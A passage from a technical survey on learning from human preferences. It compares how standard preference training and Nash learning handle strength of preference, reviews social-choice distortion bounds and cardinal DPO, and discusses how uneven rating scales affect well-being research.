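and dividing gives a ratio of at most 2.5. The corresponding proof for standard training has to use the bound twice. A high Borda score only shows that a response does well against the pool, so the proof must compare both the winner and the best response with the pool instead of with each other. This is why the guarantee for standard training is the square of the one for Nash learning.

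The guarantee concerns the worst case, and Nash learning can still make the same mistakes as standard training. The medium summary has the lowest average utility of the three, but Nash learning, like standard training, selects it because it beats each of the others. With only two options, both methods choose the one the majority prefers.

### When the model must stay near a reference model

Developers usually keep a language model close to a reference model, typically an earlier version of it. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large if the model often gives responses that the reference model almost never gives. In this setting, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best model within the permitted distance.

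The guarantee for Nash learning stays the same whatever the reference model, the permitted distance from it, or the way developers choose pairs. Both players must now stay within that distance, but the best permitted model is still a possible opponent, so the Nash model still wins at least half of the comparisons against it. The guarantee is also the same if developers penalize distance from the reference model instead of setting a fixed limit.

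Standard training can do far worse than before, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 5 and 97% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C is best on average, but the reference model almost never produces it, so training can only shift the model between A, with an average utility of 0.19, and B, with 0.03.

If C makes up 99% of the pool, the rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B wins 3.6% of these comparisons and A wins 3.2%. The majority nearly always picks C over either, so its preference for A over B has little effect on these win rates, while the small minority that loves B raises B's win rate noticeably. B therefore gets the higher reward, and training shifts the model towards B even though its average utility is less than a sixth of A's. With β = 10 and the majority's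 utility for A at 0.1, a minority of 0.02% can be enough to give B the higher reward, even though A's average utility is then about 500 times B's.

These examples require a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model produces. Developers can avoid this mismatch by having people compare responses drawn from the reference model itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of standard training can be in that case. They know only that the lower bound for the unconstrained case, about 3.5 for β = 5, still applies.

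### When do comparisons reveal the average?

Ratings, response times, and further assumptions about people and responses can all supply some of the missing information about strength of preference. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proved that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, even if people never make errors. This is compatible with the results above because the paper's model gives responses and preferences much more structure.

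They describe each response by a list of numbers, such as how detailed and how friendly it is, and each person by a list of weights, θ. A person's utility is the sum of the response's numbers multiplied by the weights. Two further assumptions do most of the work:

- Every person's weights form a vector of length 1, so that their squares add up to 1.
- Researchers can find a pair of responses that differ in any direction they like, for example with any desired trade-off between detail and friendliness.

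Suppose Alice has a weight of 1 on detail and 0 on friendliness, while Ben has −0.1 on detail and 0.995 on friendliness. If option A is more detailed than option B by 1 and equally friendly, Alice prefers A by 1 and Ben prefers B by 0.1, but their votes look equally strong. Other comparisons show that Ben would accept the extra detail for a small gain in friendliness, while Alice would not give up any detail for any gain in friendliness. Ben therefore cares little about detail relative to friendliness and, since everyone's weight vector has the same length, he cares less about detail than Alice does.

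Researchers do not need to ask Alice and Ben several questions each. They can ask every person one question, in which the difference between the two responses points in a random direction q. For someone with weights θ, let the answer be 1 if they prefer the response in direction q and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all directions,

average of (answer × q) = c·θ,

where c depends only on how many numbers describe a response. With two numbers it is 1/π. The formula follows from symmetry, because for every direction that lies to one side of θ, there is another equally far to the other side, and their sideways parts cancel. Averaging over people then gives c times the average weights, regardless of who answered which question. The average weights determine every response's average utility.

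The number of people needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is how many numbers describe a response and ε is the allowed error in the average weights. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so the method could easily require hundreds of thousands of people.

One comparison per person does not show how much people disagree. If half the population has weights θ and the other half has the opposite weights, every vote is a tie, whatever θ is, so we would learn that the average is zero but not what people disagree about. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, because they show which opinions go together. A single graded comparison per person, which asks whether one response is better by at least some threshold, also suffices for almost every threshold.

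### What if people's weights differ in length?

The assumption of equal length is a strong form of interpersonal comparability. Suppose 60% of people give more detail a weight of 1, and 40% give it a weight of −2. The true average weight is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Halving the second group's weights would not change their error-free choices, so the method estimates an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and leads to more detail when less would be better. More comparisons per person would not correct this. Ge and colleagues extend their results to Bradley–Terry errors, but still assume equal lengths.

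With Bradley–Terry errors, freely chosen comparisons can help even if lengths differ. In the first example, 20% of people prefer A by 1, 80% prefer B by 0.1, and A wins half the time. If utility is a weighted sum, we can replace A and B with two responses that differ in the same way but only a tenth as much. Everyone's preference is then a tenth as strong, and the logistic curve is almost straight for such small differences. The response on A's side wins 51.4% of comparisons, so we correctly infer that A is better on average. Detecting such a small lead takes about 5,000 comparisons, and the result depends on the exact form of people's errors when two responses are nearly the same.

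Developers cannot choose directions so freely in practice, because text has to make sense and making a response friendlier often changes its length and content. Ge and colleagues present their results as a theoretical upper limit on what can be learned from comparisons, and leave more limited sets of comparisons to future work.

### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) allow people to differ in how strongly they feel, but assume instead that individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. For every person who likes A more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. These deviations cancel out, so A wins more than half of its comparisons with B exactly when its average utility is higher.

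Standard training can still give the wrong ranking under this assumption because it tries to match the sizes of win rates as well as which side of 50% they fall on. Aouad and colleagues show what this does when utility is a weighted sum and the differences between responses follow a bell curve. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average in which each person counts in proportion to

P × (1 − P),

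averaged over comparisons, where P is the probability that the person picks the first response. This product is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and close to zero for someone who is nearly certain. The people who care most therefore count least.

The sign estimator fits a reward function that matches as many individual choices as possible, ignoring the size of the predicted win rates. With unlimited data, it matches the majority preference on every pair that people compare, and therefore the average preference if the symmetry assumption is correct. It recovers the direction of the average weights, which is enough to rank responses, but not their length. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

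Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs, and fitted weights to these probabilities. They then treated the fitted weights as the true ones and used them to generate random choices.

| Method | Angle between estimated and true average weights | Pairs ranked differently from the true average |
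|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63° | 12% |
| Sign estimator | 41° | 8% |

The sign estimator also did better than a method that used records of who made each choice to sort people into two, three or five groups. The simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the estimator seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. But the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model by construction, so the test cannot show whether real people's errors take that form.

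The table also contains evidence against the assumption that comparisons are freely chosen. If the pairs had differed in every direction equally often, an angle of 63° would have led to disagreement on 63/180 of them, or 35%. The actual figure was 12%, so these ordinary question-and-answer pairs cover the possible directions very unevenly.

Symmetry rules out the cases that cause the largest losses. In another example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by some larger amount, with β = 1. Standard training and the sign estimator both select A, however much the minority would lose, because A wins at least 51% of comparisons. If the minority prefers B by 10, the average loss from choosing A is 2.3. Pooled comparisons of A and B are not enough to tell whether people's preferences are symmetric or like those in this example.

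### Keeping track of who made each comparison

Shirali and colleagues ask what developers could do if they knew more about the people who made the comparisons. They first show why average utility is a natural target. Developers can rank responses by average utility without setting a common zero point for everyone. If they instead maximise the utility of the worst-off person, the chosen response can change depending on where they put each person's zero. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem, and the average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

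Shirali and colleagues then prove that nobody can, in general, learn this average from anonymous comparisons. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same person, developers can partly correct DPO for differences between people. If every type of person judges every pair, a corrected version of DPO can find the best model, but it learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. They also prove that no such correction can use the remaining pairs and still guarantee finding the best model. Developers who want to use all the data would have to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which takes more compute and storage.

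## How much do a few ratings or strength-of-preference answers help?

Comparisons show little about how strongly people feel, so the obvious remedy is to ask them. We assume for now that everyone answers truthfully and on the same scale, so that a rating of 7 or "strongly" means the same thing for everyone.

### One extra question in the vote between A and B

In the vote, 60 people chose A, 40 chose B, and each person's utility difference was between −1 and 1. Suppose we ask everyone whether their difference is at least 0.5 in size, and 10 of the 60 who chose A and 30 of the 40 who chose B say yes.

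| Answer | People | Lowest advantage of A for each | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer A | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mildly prefer A | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mildly prefer B | 10 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Strongly prefer B | 30 | −1 | −0.5 |

The sharp bounds on A's average advantage are now

lowest = (10 × 0.5 + 50 × 0 − 10 × 0.5 − 30 × 1) / 100 = −0.30

highest = (10 × 1 + 50 × 0.5 − 10 × 0 − 30 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.20.

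The range used to run from −0.4 to 0.6, so one question has halved its width. The half-width falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The answers also change the safer choice from A to B. A could now lose 0.30 and B only 0.20, so a planner who must pick one should pick B, even though most people voted for A. A planner who can randomise should choose A with probability 0.4, which cuts the worst-case expected regret from 0.24 to 0.12.

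We still can't be sure which option is better on average. We could have concluded that A was better if A's strong supporters had outnumbered B's strong supporters by at least 40, but no answers could have proved that B was better. Even if all 40 of B's supporters felt strongly and none of A's did, the 40 might lose only 0.5 each from A while the 60 gained almost 0.5 each.

A threshold of 0.5 always halves the range, whatever people answer. With any other threshold, the reduction depends on the answers. If we ask about 0.2 and 90% of people have smaller differences, the range's width falls to 0.26, but if 90% have larger ones, it falls only to 0.74. Finer grades narrow the range more reliably. With k grades of equal width for each option's supporters, its width is 1/k.

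Researchers can question a random sample instead of everyone. If 400 people sampled at random from a large population reported their exact differences, the standard error of the average would be at most 0.05, which is a tenth of the half-width that choices alone leave.

### Why rankings of many options do badly

Rating every option takes a lot of effort when there are many, and most people find ranking easier. Social choice researchers have therefore asked how much distortion falls if people add a few ratings to a full ranking.

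Rankings alone can lead to very poor choices. Suppose 80 people rank ten options, and each person's utilities are at least zero and add up to 1. Eight of the options are each the favourite of ten people. The other two, X and Y, are each the second choice of 40 people, and people with the same favourite also have the same second choice.

If a voting rule selects one of the favourites, the ten people who rank it first may value every option at 0.1, and everyone else may place no value on it. Its total utility is then 1. If those ten people rank Y second, the 40 people who rank X second may each value X at 0.5. X's total utility is then 21, including 0.1 from each of the ten. Selecting X or Y is no safer, because people may value only their favourites, and both X and Y would then have a total utility of 0.

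*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) explains that the distortion of any deterministic rule (one that does not randomise) grows at least in proportion to m², where m is the number of options. Choosing the option that the most people rank first does about as well as any other such rule. With n people, at least n/m rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its total utility is at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so the best option's total is at most m² times the winner's.

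### Asking about favourites

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens if each person also reports a few utilities. Under its simplest rule, each person reports how much their favourite option is worth to them. The rule adds up these values for each option and selects the one with the highest total.

If the winning total is W, no option can be worth more than m × W. The people who rank an option first contribute at most W to its value. Everyone else values it no more than their own favourite, so they contribute at most W for each of the other m − 1 options, or (m − 1) × W altogether. One question per person therefore reduces the distortion from order m² to at most m. The bound of m holds even if people's utilities add up to different amounts.

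In the example with 80 people, the 10 who value everything equally would answer 0.1, the 40 who rank X second would answer 0.5, and the other 30 would answer 1. The rule selects a favourite with a total of 10, while X has a total of 21, so X is still better, but only by a factor of 2.1.

Asking each person about their top λ options instead of just one lowers the guarantee to

1 + (m − 1)/λ.

With ten options, asking about the top three guarantees a distortion of at most 4.

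### Placing the questions by binary search

The utilities near the top of a ranking may all be similar, so asking about each of them can waste questions. Amanatidis and colleagues therefore look for the places in the ranking where utility drops. With 100 options, the simplest version of their method works as follows:

1. Ask for the utility of the person's favourite. Suppose the answer is 50.
2. Set a cut-off at a tenth of that, which is 5.
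3. Ask about an option halfway down the ranking. If it is worth less than 5, ask about one halfway up the part above it, and otherwise about one halfway down the part below it.
4. Keep halving in this way. After about seven questions, this finds the last option worth at least 5, say the 31st.
5. Count the favourite as 50, the options from 2nd to 31st as 5 each, and the rest as 0.
6. Add up these approximate utilities over all the people and select the option with the highest total.

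This procedure may undervalue an option above the cut-off by a factor of at most 10. It also ignores options below the cut-off, each worth less than a tenth of the person's favourite. The utilities of everyone's favourites add up to at most 100 times the winner's total utility, so the ignored utilities of any one option add up to at most 10 times that total. The distortion is therefore at most 10 + 10 = 20.

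More cut-offs make the approximation finer. With k cut-offs, each lower than the one before by a factor of m^(1/(k+1)), the distortion is at most

2 × m^(1/(k+1)),

and each person answers about k × log₂ m + 1 questions. A single cut-off thus needs about log m questions and gives a distortion of order √m. If k is about log₂ m, each person answers roughly (log₂ m)² questions and the distortion stays below 4 however many options there are.

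The table compares the guarantees of the two methods when they ask the same number of questions.

| Options | Questions per person | Guarantee from asking about the top options | Guarantee from binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| 100 | 43 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 668 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 346 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 183 | 56 | 3.9 |

With 100 options, the simpler method has the better guarantee. Binary search is worthwhile only with far more options, and people are unlikely to rank 10,000 options by hand. The results are best read as showing how much information a few well-placed ratings contain, not as a practical survey design.

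An easier method is to ask people for one number for their favourite, then ask only whether it is more than ten times as good as some other option. If everyone's utilities add up to 1, even that number is unnecessary. For example, someone whose other two options are each half as good as their favourite must value the favourite at 0.5. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that about (log m)² such comparisons per person are enough to keep the distortion constant. But without the number, the method depends on the assumption that utilities add up to 1, because comparisons within one person's ranking don't put different people's utilities on a common scale.

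The answers don't have to be exact. If every answer is within a fixed factor of the truth, the guarantees weaken only by a fixed factor. For the rule that asks about top options, answers between half and twice the true value weaken the guarantee at most fourfold.

### How few questions could be enough?

No other way of using a single question can do much better than the simple rule. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite among 102 options. Everyone ranks the remaining two options, X and Y, second and third, and half put X ahead of Y. The one question has to be about the favourite, because a favourite that nobody asked about could be worth more than all the other options combined.

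Suppose everyone says that their favourite is worth 1. If the rule selects one of these favourites, its total value may be 1 while X's is 100, because X may be worth 1 to everyone. If the rule selects Y, Y may be worthless to everyone while X is worth 1 to the 50 people who rank X second. The same could happen with X and Y swapped. The distortion must therefore grow in proportion to m. If each person's utilities add up to 1, Amanatidis and colleagues could prove only that the distortion grows at least as fast as √m.

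For λ questions per person and unrestricted utilities, they proved that the distortion is at least of order

m^(1/(2(λ+1))) / (λ + 1).

Keeping it constant therefore takes more than about log m / log log m questions, while their method uses (log m)². They conjectured that a fixed number of questions could bring it down to √m, and that about log m questions could keep it constant.

Later work showed that asking each person only a few questions can greatly reduce distortion. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) studies problems such as assigning n items to n people. With one question per person, distortion still grows in proportion to n, but two questions reduce it to order √n. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) extends this result to any fixed number of questions, both for assigning items and for choosing one option for everybody. With λ questions per person, the best achievable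 distortion is on the order of the λ-th root of the number of options. For 1,000 options, this is about 32 with two questions and 10 with three, up to a constant factor.

*The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) studies how to pair members of two groups so that no two people would both rather be with each other than with their partners. Asking each person one question guarantees a distortion of 2, but getting close to 1, the best possible, can take many more questions.

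### Marking strong preferences when utilities are distances

Distortion is much lower if people and options can be placed on a map, such as a map of possible hospital sites or political positions, and each person prefers closer options. The best option is then the one with the smallest total distance to everyone, and distortion compares the chosen option's total with that minimum.

Suppose options A and B are 1 kilometre apart. Half the people live midway between them and vote for A, and the other half live next to B. The average distance to A is 0.75 kilometres and to B it is 0.25, so a rule that breaks the tie in A's favour has a distortion of 3. A deterministic rule that Vasilis Gkatzelis and colleagues published in 2020 never has a distortion above 3, for any number of options. Distances limit how much people's strength of preference can differ, so rankings alone leave much less room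 for error.

Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) asked in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* whether voters could lower this figure by marking some preferences in their rankings as strong. A preference counts as strong if the better option is at most α times as far from the voter as the next one in the ranking, so with α = 0.5 it must be at most half as far.

How much these marks help depends on whether voters have to make them. If marks are optional, the worst case is that nobody makes any, and the best possible distortion is still 3. If voters must mark every strong preference, a missing mark shows that the two options are at fairly similar distances from the voter. In the example, the people living next to B would have to mark their preference and the people in the middle would not, which shows that B is the better choice.

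For voters who mark every strong preference, Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed a rule whose guarantee depends on how far down the rankings the first marks appear. With α = 0.5, their formulas give these limits:

| Everyone's first strong preference comes no later than | Distortion at most |
|---|---|
| Between their 2nd and 3rd options | 2.5 |
| Between their 3rd and 4th options | 2.65 |
| Between their 4th and 5th options | 2.86 |

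A few exceptions weaken the guarantee only slightly. If 5% of voters have their first strong preference further down their ranking than the first row allows, a slightly modified rule still guarantees a distortion of at most 2.68. Abbaszadeh and colleagues argue that most voters have a small set of options they like much more than the rest. Without that assumption, the extra information helps little. For α = 0.5 and ten options, they prove that no deterministic rule can then guarantee a distortion below 2.88.

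The improvement is larger with two options on a straight line, but it depends on α, the threshold for a strong preference. No deterministic rule can then guarantee less than the larger of (3 − α)/(1 + α) and 1 + 2α. This limit is 3 when α is 0 or 1, where the marks are almost useless, and reaches its minimum of 1.83 at α ≈ 0.41. Abbaszadeh and colleagues conjecture that their rule for this case achieves the limit, and a computer check of every possible split of 1,000 voters supports the conjecture.

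Even voluntary marks are worth using when people provide them. With α = 0.5 and ten options, ignoring the marks makes the distortion at least 2.8 times as high in some elections.

### Using predicted utilities that may be wrong

A planner could predict people's ratings instead of asking for them, perhaps with a machine learning model. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) studies rules that combine correct rankings with predicted utilities that may be completely wrong. It calculates each rule's distortion when the predictions are accurate (its consistency) and when they are the worst possible (its robustness).

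A planner who fully trusted an accurate prediction would always choose the best option. But a deterministic rule that limits the damage from bad predictions can do much worse than this, even when the prediction is correct. Suppose every option except X is the favourite of an equal share of people, everyone ranks X second, and the prediction is that each person values their favourite and X at 0.5 each. If the planner selects X and people in fact value only their favourites, X is worthless and the distortion is infinite. If the planner selects anything else and the prediction is correct, the distortion is m − 1. So no deterministic rule can have a consistency below m − 1 without risking unbounded distortion when the prediction is wrong.

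Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found the best compromise, up to constant factors, between limiting distortion when predictions are accurate and limiting it when they are not. For each option, their rule adds up the predicted utilities of the people who rank it first. Among the options whose total is at least 1/λ of the highest, it selects the one that the most people rank first. The planner can set λ anywhere from 1 to m, the number of options. The distortion is at most λ × m if the predictions are accurate and m³/λ if they are not. With ten options, setting λ = 1 limits distortion to 10 if the predictions are accurate and 1,000 if they are not, while setting λ = 10 limits it to 100 in both cases.

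These results look much worse than those for inaccurate ratings because they allow errors of any size. When errors are small, the guarantee worsens gradually. For example, with λ = 1, if the predictions overstate the winner's standing relative to the leading option by a factor of two, the distortion is at most 2m instead of m.

A planner can limit the loss from inaccurate predictions by tossing a coin to decide whether to select the option with the highest predicted total utility or use the best rule based on rankings. The expected utility is then at least half of the best possible if the predictions are accurate, and at least half of what the rankings alone would achieve if they are not.

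Assigning items to people is easier than choosing one option for everybody. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that a planner can follow the predictions completely and still keep worst-case distortion to order n², matching the best deterministic rule based on rankings alone. The assignment with the highest predicted utility can always give at least one person their favourite item, which prevents total failure.

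### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum proved that ordinal comparisons cannot always identify the best model. They consider two sets of preferences that agree on which response to each prompt is better but differ on which prompts matter most. Both sets produce the same comparisons, so any method that uses only comparisons selects the same model for both, even when the best models differ. Whitfill and Slocum also tested strength-of-preference questions on language models.

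Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would hypothetically pay, out of a fixed budget for all the prompts, to replace the worse response with the better one. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a response rated 5 out of 5 may not be five times as good as one rated 1. They prove that exact answers for every prompt and pair of responses are enough to find the best model, if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person answering.

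Five people judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. They reported that naming an amount made each judgment take only 6–10% longer. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that the five people's preferences vary equally in strength.

The amounts seem sensible. One person gave a high value of 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures, while a pair of accurate explanations of "nuclear family" received only 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts cluster more tightly around zero than a logistic distribution would, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. The evidence is weak because the model describes random errors in judging a given pair, not how preferences vary between pairs.

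To use the amounts in training, they modified DPO. Standard DPO uses only which response won, while their version, cardinal DPO, fits the difference between the two responses' implied rewards to the stated amount. On new pairs, cardinal DPO's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than standard DPO's. Part of this gap is expected, since only cardinal DPO was trained to predict the amounts.

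A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and standard DPO in 83%. Their selections differed in only 48 cases, in which cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and standard DPO 33% (some were ties, which count as correct for both).

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on simulated preferences, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than standard DPO did after 14,000. They conclude that strength-of-preference data would be worth collecting even if developers could collect only a tenth as much of it. But the simulated answers contained no human error, so these results are close to a best case.

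The gains were smaller when they trained the same model on the real answers:

| Measure | Standard DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by another language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
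| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO was right about as often as the standard method, but more often on the pairs that mattered most to people. It did worse on style, as one would expect from a method that gives small improvements less weight. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose by about 55%, but from such a low base that this is only two more wins per hundred.

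## What if people use rating scales differently?

Strength-of-preference answers halved the range in the vote between A and B, but only because we assumed that everyone who said "strongly" meant a utility difference of at least 0.5. People may have different thresholds for saying "strongly", and we may not know what they are.

Call the threshold t. Among A's 60 supporters, 10 said they felt strongly and 50 did not, while among B's 40 supporters the figures were 30 and 10. If everyone shares the same t, the sharp bounds on A's average advantage are

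lowest = (10·t + 50·0 − 10·t − 30·1) / 100 = −0.30

highest = (10·1 + 50·t − 10·0 − 30·t) / 100 = 0.10 + 0.20·t.

If people share a threshold t but we don't know its value, we have to allow for a threshold of 1, so the range is −0.30 to 0.30. If each person has a private threshold, one person's "strongly" may describe a tiny preference and another's "mildly" a huge one. The answers then contain no information about strength, and the range returns to −0.4 to 0.6. The extra question had narrowed the range by 0.5, of which 0.4 came from assuming a shared threshold and only 0.1 from knowing its value.

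| Threshold for "strongly" | Lowest advantage of A | Highest | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Differs between people, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| The same for everyone, but unknown | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Differs between people and unknown | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Private thresholds are less of a problem if they are unrelated to what people want. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 among people with any given preference. Someone with a difference of 0.3 then has a 30% chance of calling it strong, so the share of people who say "strongly" equals the average strength of preference, apart from sampling error. The average strength is then 10/60 for A's supporters and 30/40 for B's, and A's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.17 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.2. But we can't use the answers to test this assumption, because B's supporters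 may just say "strongly" more readily.

### Relabelling a happiness scale

Even if everyone uses a scale the same way, its steps may not be equal. Many surveys ask whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of two groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such answers almost never show which is happier on average.

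Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in both groups. The first group has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Now replace each person's happiness x with e^(cx), where c is positive. This keeps everyone in the same order, and if we move the cut-offs between the answers in the same way, nobody's answer changes. But the average of e^(cx) for a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

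exp(c·μ + c²·σ²/2).

This is exp(c + 0.5·c²) for the first group and exp(0.8·c + 1.125·c²) for the second. The second is larger when 0.625·c² > 0.2·c, or when c exceeds 0.32.

The ranking reverses because the second group has more people at both extremes. About 7% of its members are above 3 and about 12% are below −1, compared with 2% of the first group at each extreme. The new scale stretches the top and compresses the bottom, so very happy people count for more. If the more varied group had the higher mean, stretching the bottom instead would reverse the ranking.

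If the standard deviations are equal, no value of c reverses the order. Bond and Lang note that the usual statistical models can therefore identify the ranking only if the two groups' standard deviations are exactly equal. Without assuming a bell curve, we would need to know that one group has a larger share of people above every possible level of happiness. With three possible answers, we can check this at only two cut-offs. People who give the same answer may still differ in happiness, although response times can give some evidence of these differences.

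A companion set of replications, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, examines nine well-known findings, including that happiness is U-shaped over the life course, that women's happiness has declined and that disability makes people less happy. None of them follows from the survey answers without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

### How uneven are the steps?

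Bond and Lang allow any relabelling that preserves order, including ones that few people would find believable. In reply, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ask how uneven a scale's steps must be to overturn a result, and then how uneven they are likely to be. Their measure is

C = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (largest possible standard deviation).

C is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale.

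Suppose two groups answer a question on a scale with four answers. Compared with group 2, group 1's share of people above the lowest answer is 8 percentage points higher, its share above the second-lowest is 2 points higher, and its share giving the top answer is 4 points lower. The difference between the groups' averages is the sum of these three figures, each multiplied by the size of its step. With equal steps, group 1 is ahead, since 8 + 2 − 4 = 6. If the steps are in the ratio 1:2:3, the groups tie, because 8 × 1 + 2 × 2 − 4 × 3 = 0. This is the least uneven scale that removes group 1's lead, and its C is 0.29. If group 1 had been ahead at every step, no relabelling could have reversed the ranking.

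To find out which values of C are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Participants then set a slider for each number to show how far apart they had taken the answers to be. The average C was 0.17 after corrections for careless or incomplete adjustment of the sliders. About 36% of participants said they meant the steps between answers to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5.

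Other methods gave broadly similar results, although each needs an assumption of its own:

| Method | Average C | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Position sliders | 0.17 | People can report how they used the scale |
| Tell a random half to treat the steps as equal | 0.12 | They follow the instruction |
| Rate own height from 0 to 10, then report it | 0.14 | People use height and happiness scales alike |
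| The same with weight | 0.17–0.24 | People use weight and happiness scales alike |
| State the size of each step | 0.12 | People can judge the steps consistently |

Kaiser and Lepinteur treat values of C from 0.15 to 0.20 as plausible and call them mildly non-linear. That description may be too reassuring, because an 11-point scale on which five steps are three times as large as the other five has a C of just 0.17. If an 11-point scale ran evenly from −2 to 4, a C of about 0.15 would be enough to reverse the order of the two bell-curve groups above.

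Kaiser and Lepinteur also cite a 2022 study by Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, which found that satisfaction with a job, home or health predicts later decisions to leave in a nearly linear way. If a fall from 8 to 7 raises the chance of quitting a job about as much as a fall from 4 to 3, the two steps may well be the same size. But this follows only if the chance of quitting rises evenly as welfare falls. If each unit of lost welfare raises that chance more for people who are already unhappy, equal effects on quitting would imply unequal steps.

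Kaiser and Lepinteur found that characteristics such as age, income and education explain less than 6% of the variation in how unevenly people space the answers. This makes differences in spacing less likely to distort comparisons between large groups. But none of this shows that people share a scale, because two people can both space the answers evenly and still mean different things by a 7.

Calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing, can help with that problem. Suppose we describe someone whose utility difference between A and B is 0.5, and ask all 100 voters whether that person has a strong preference. Anyone who says yes has a threshold of at most 0.5, and anyone who says no has a higher one. Voters who say yes but called their own preference mild must therefore have a difference below 0.5, and those who say no but called their own strong must have one above 0.5.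 The other two combinations of answers don't narrow the voter's difference any further. If half the people in each of the four groups of voters say yes, the range for A's average advantage is −0.35 to 0.40. Its width of 0.75 is halfway between the widths for private thresholds and for a known common threshold. The method still assumes that all voters imagine the same strength of preference when they read the description.

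### How many published findings could be reversed?

Kaiser and Lepinteur applied their measure to 28,522 estimates reproduced from 73 papers on well-being, published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. The estimates describe how well-being varies with factors such as income, age or a change in policy. For each one, they calculated the smallest C that would reverse its sign, turning an apparent benefit into a harm or vice versa. They also checked statistical significance, using the usual standard that chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5% of the time.

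| Change in the result | Possible with a plausible C | Possible with any relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate changes sign | 25% | 60% |
| A significant main finding becomes insignificant | 15% | 24% |
| An insignificant main finding becomes significant | 30% | 60% |

The first row overstates how fragile the literature is, because 81% of the estimates concern background variables that the papers did not report. Almost none of the statistically significant main findings changed sign under a plausible relabelling. Estimates from natural experiments and randomised trials were also harder to reverse. But about 85% of the weakest significant findings, those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, lost their significance at plausible values of C.

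Well-being scales are no more vulnerable to relabelling than other scales that economists use. In papers from the top five journals, some relabelling could reverse 41% of estimates for well-being, compared with 44% for political preferences, 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

The sizes of effects are much less certain than their signs, and welfare calculations need the sizes. Economists often put a money value on a harm by comparing its effect on life satisfaction with the effect of income. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, unemployment lowered life evaluation 1.65 times as much as a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income increased it. With equal steps, someone with the median income of $54,000 would therefore need an extra

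$54,000 × (e^1.65 − 1) ≈ $226,000

a year to make up for being unemployed. If C can be as high as 0.2, the amount could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Unemployment is clearly bad for people throughout this range, but a planner deciding how much to spend on preventing it faces a half-width of $63,000 per person per year, before allowing for sampling error or for other causes of the difference.

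Across nine studies, the average ratio of the two effects could be anywhere from 2 to 5 under plausible relabellings of the rating scale, which is an even wider range. Because income enters as a logarithm, a ratio of 2 means the other effect is as large as that of multiplying a person's income by about 7, and a ratio of 5 means multiplying it by about 148.

### Combining what people say with what they do

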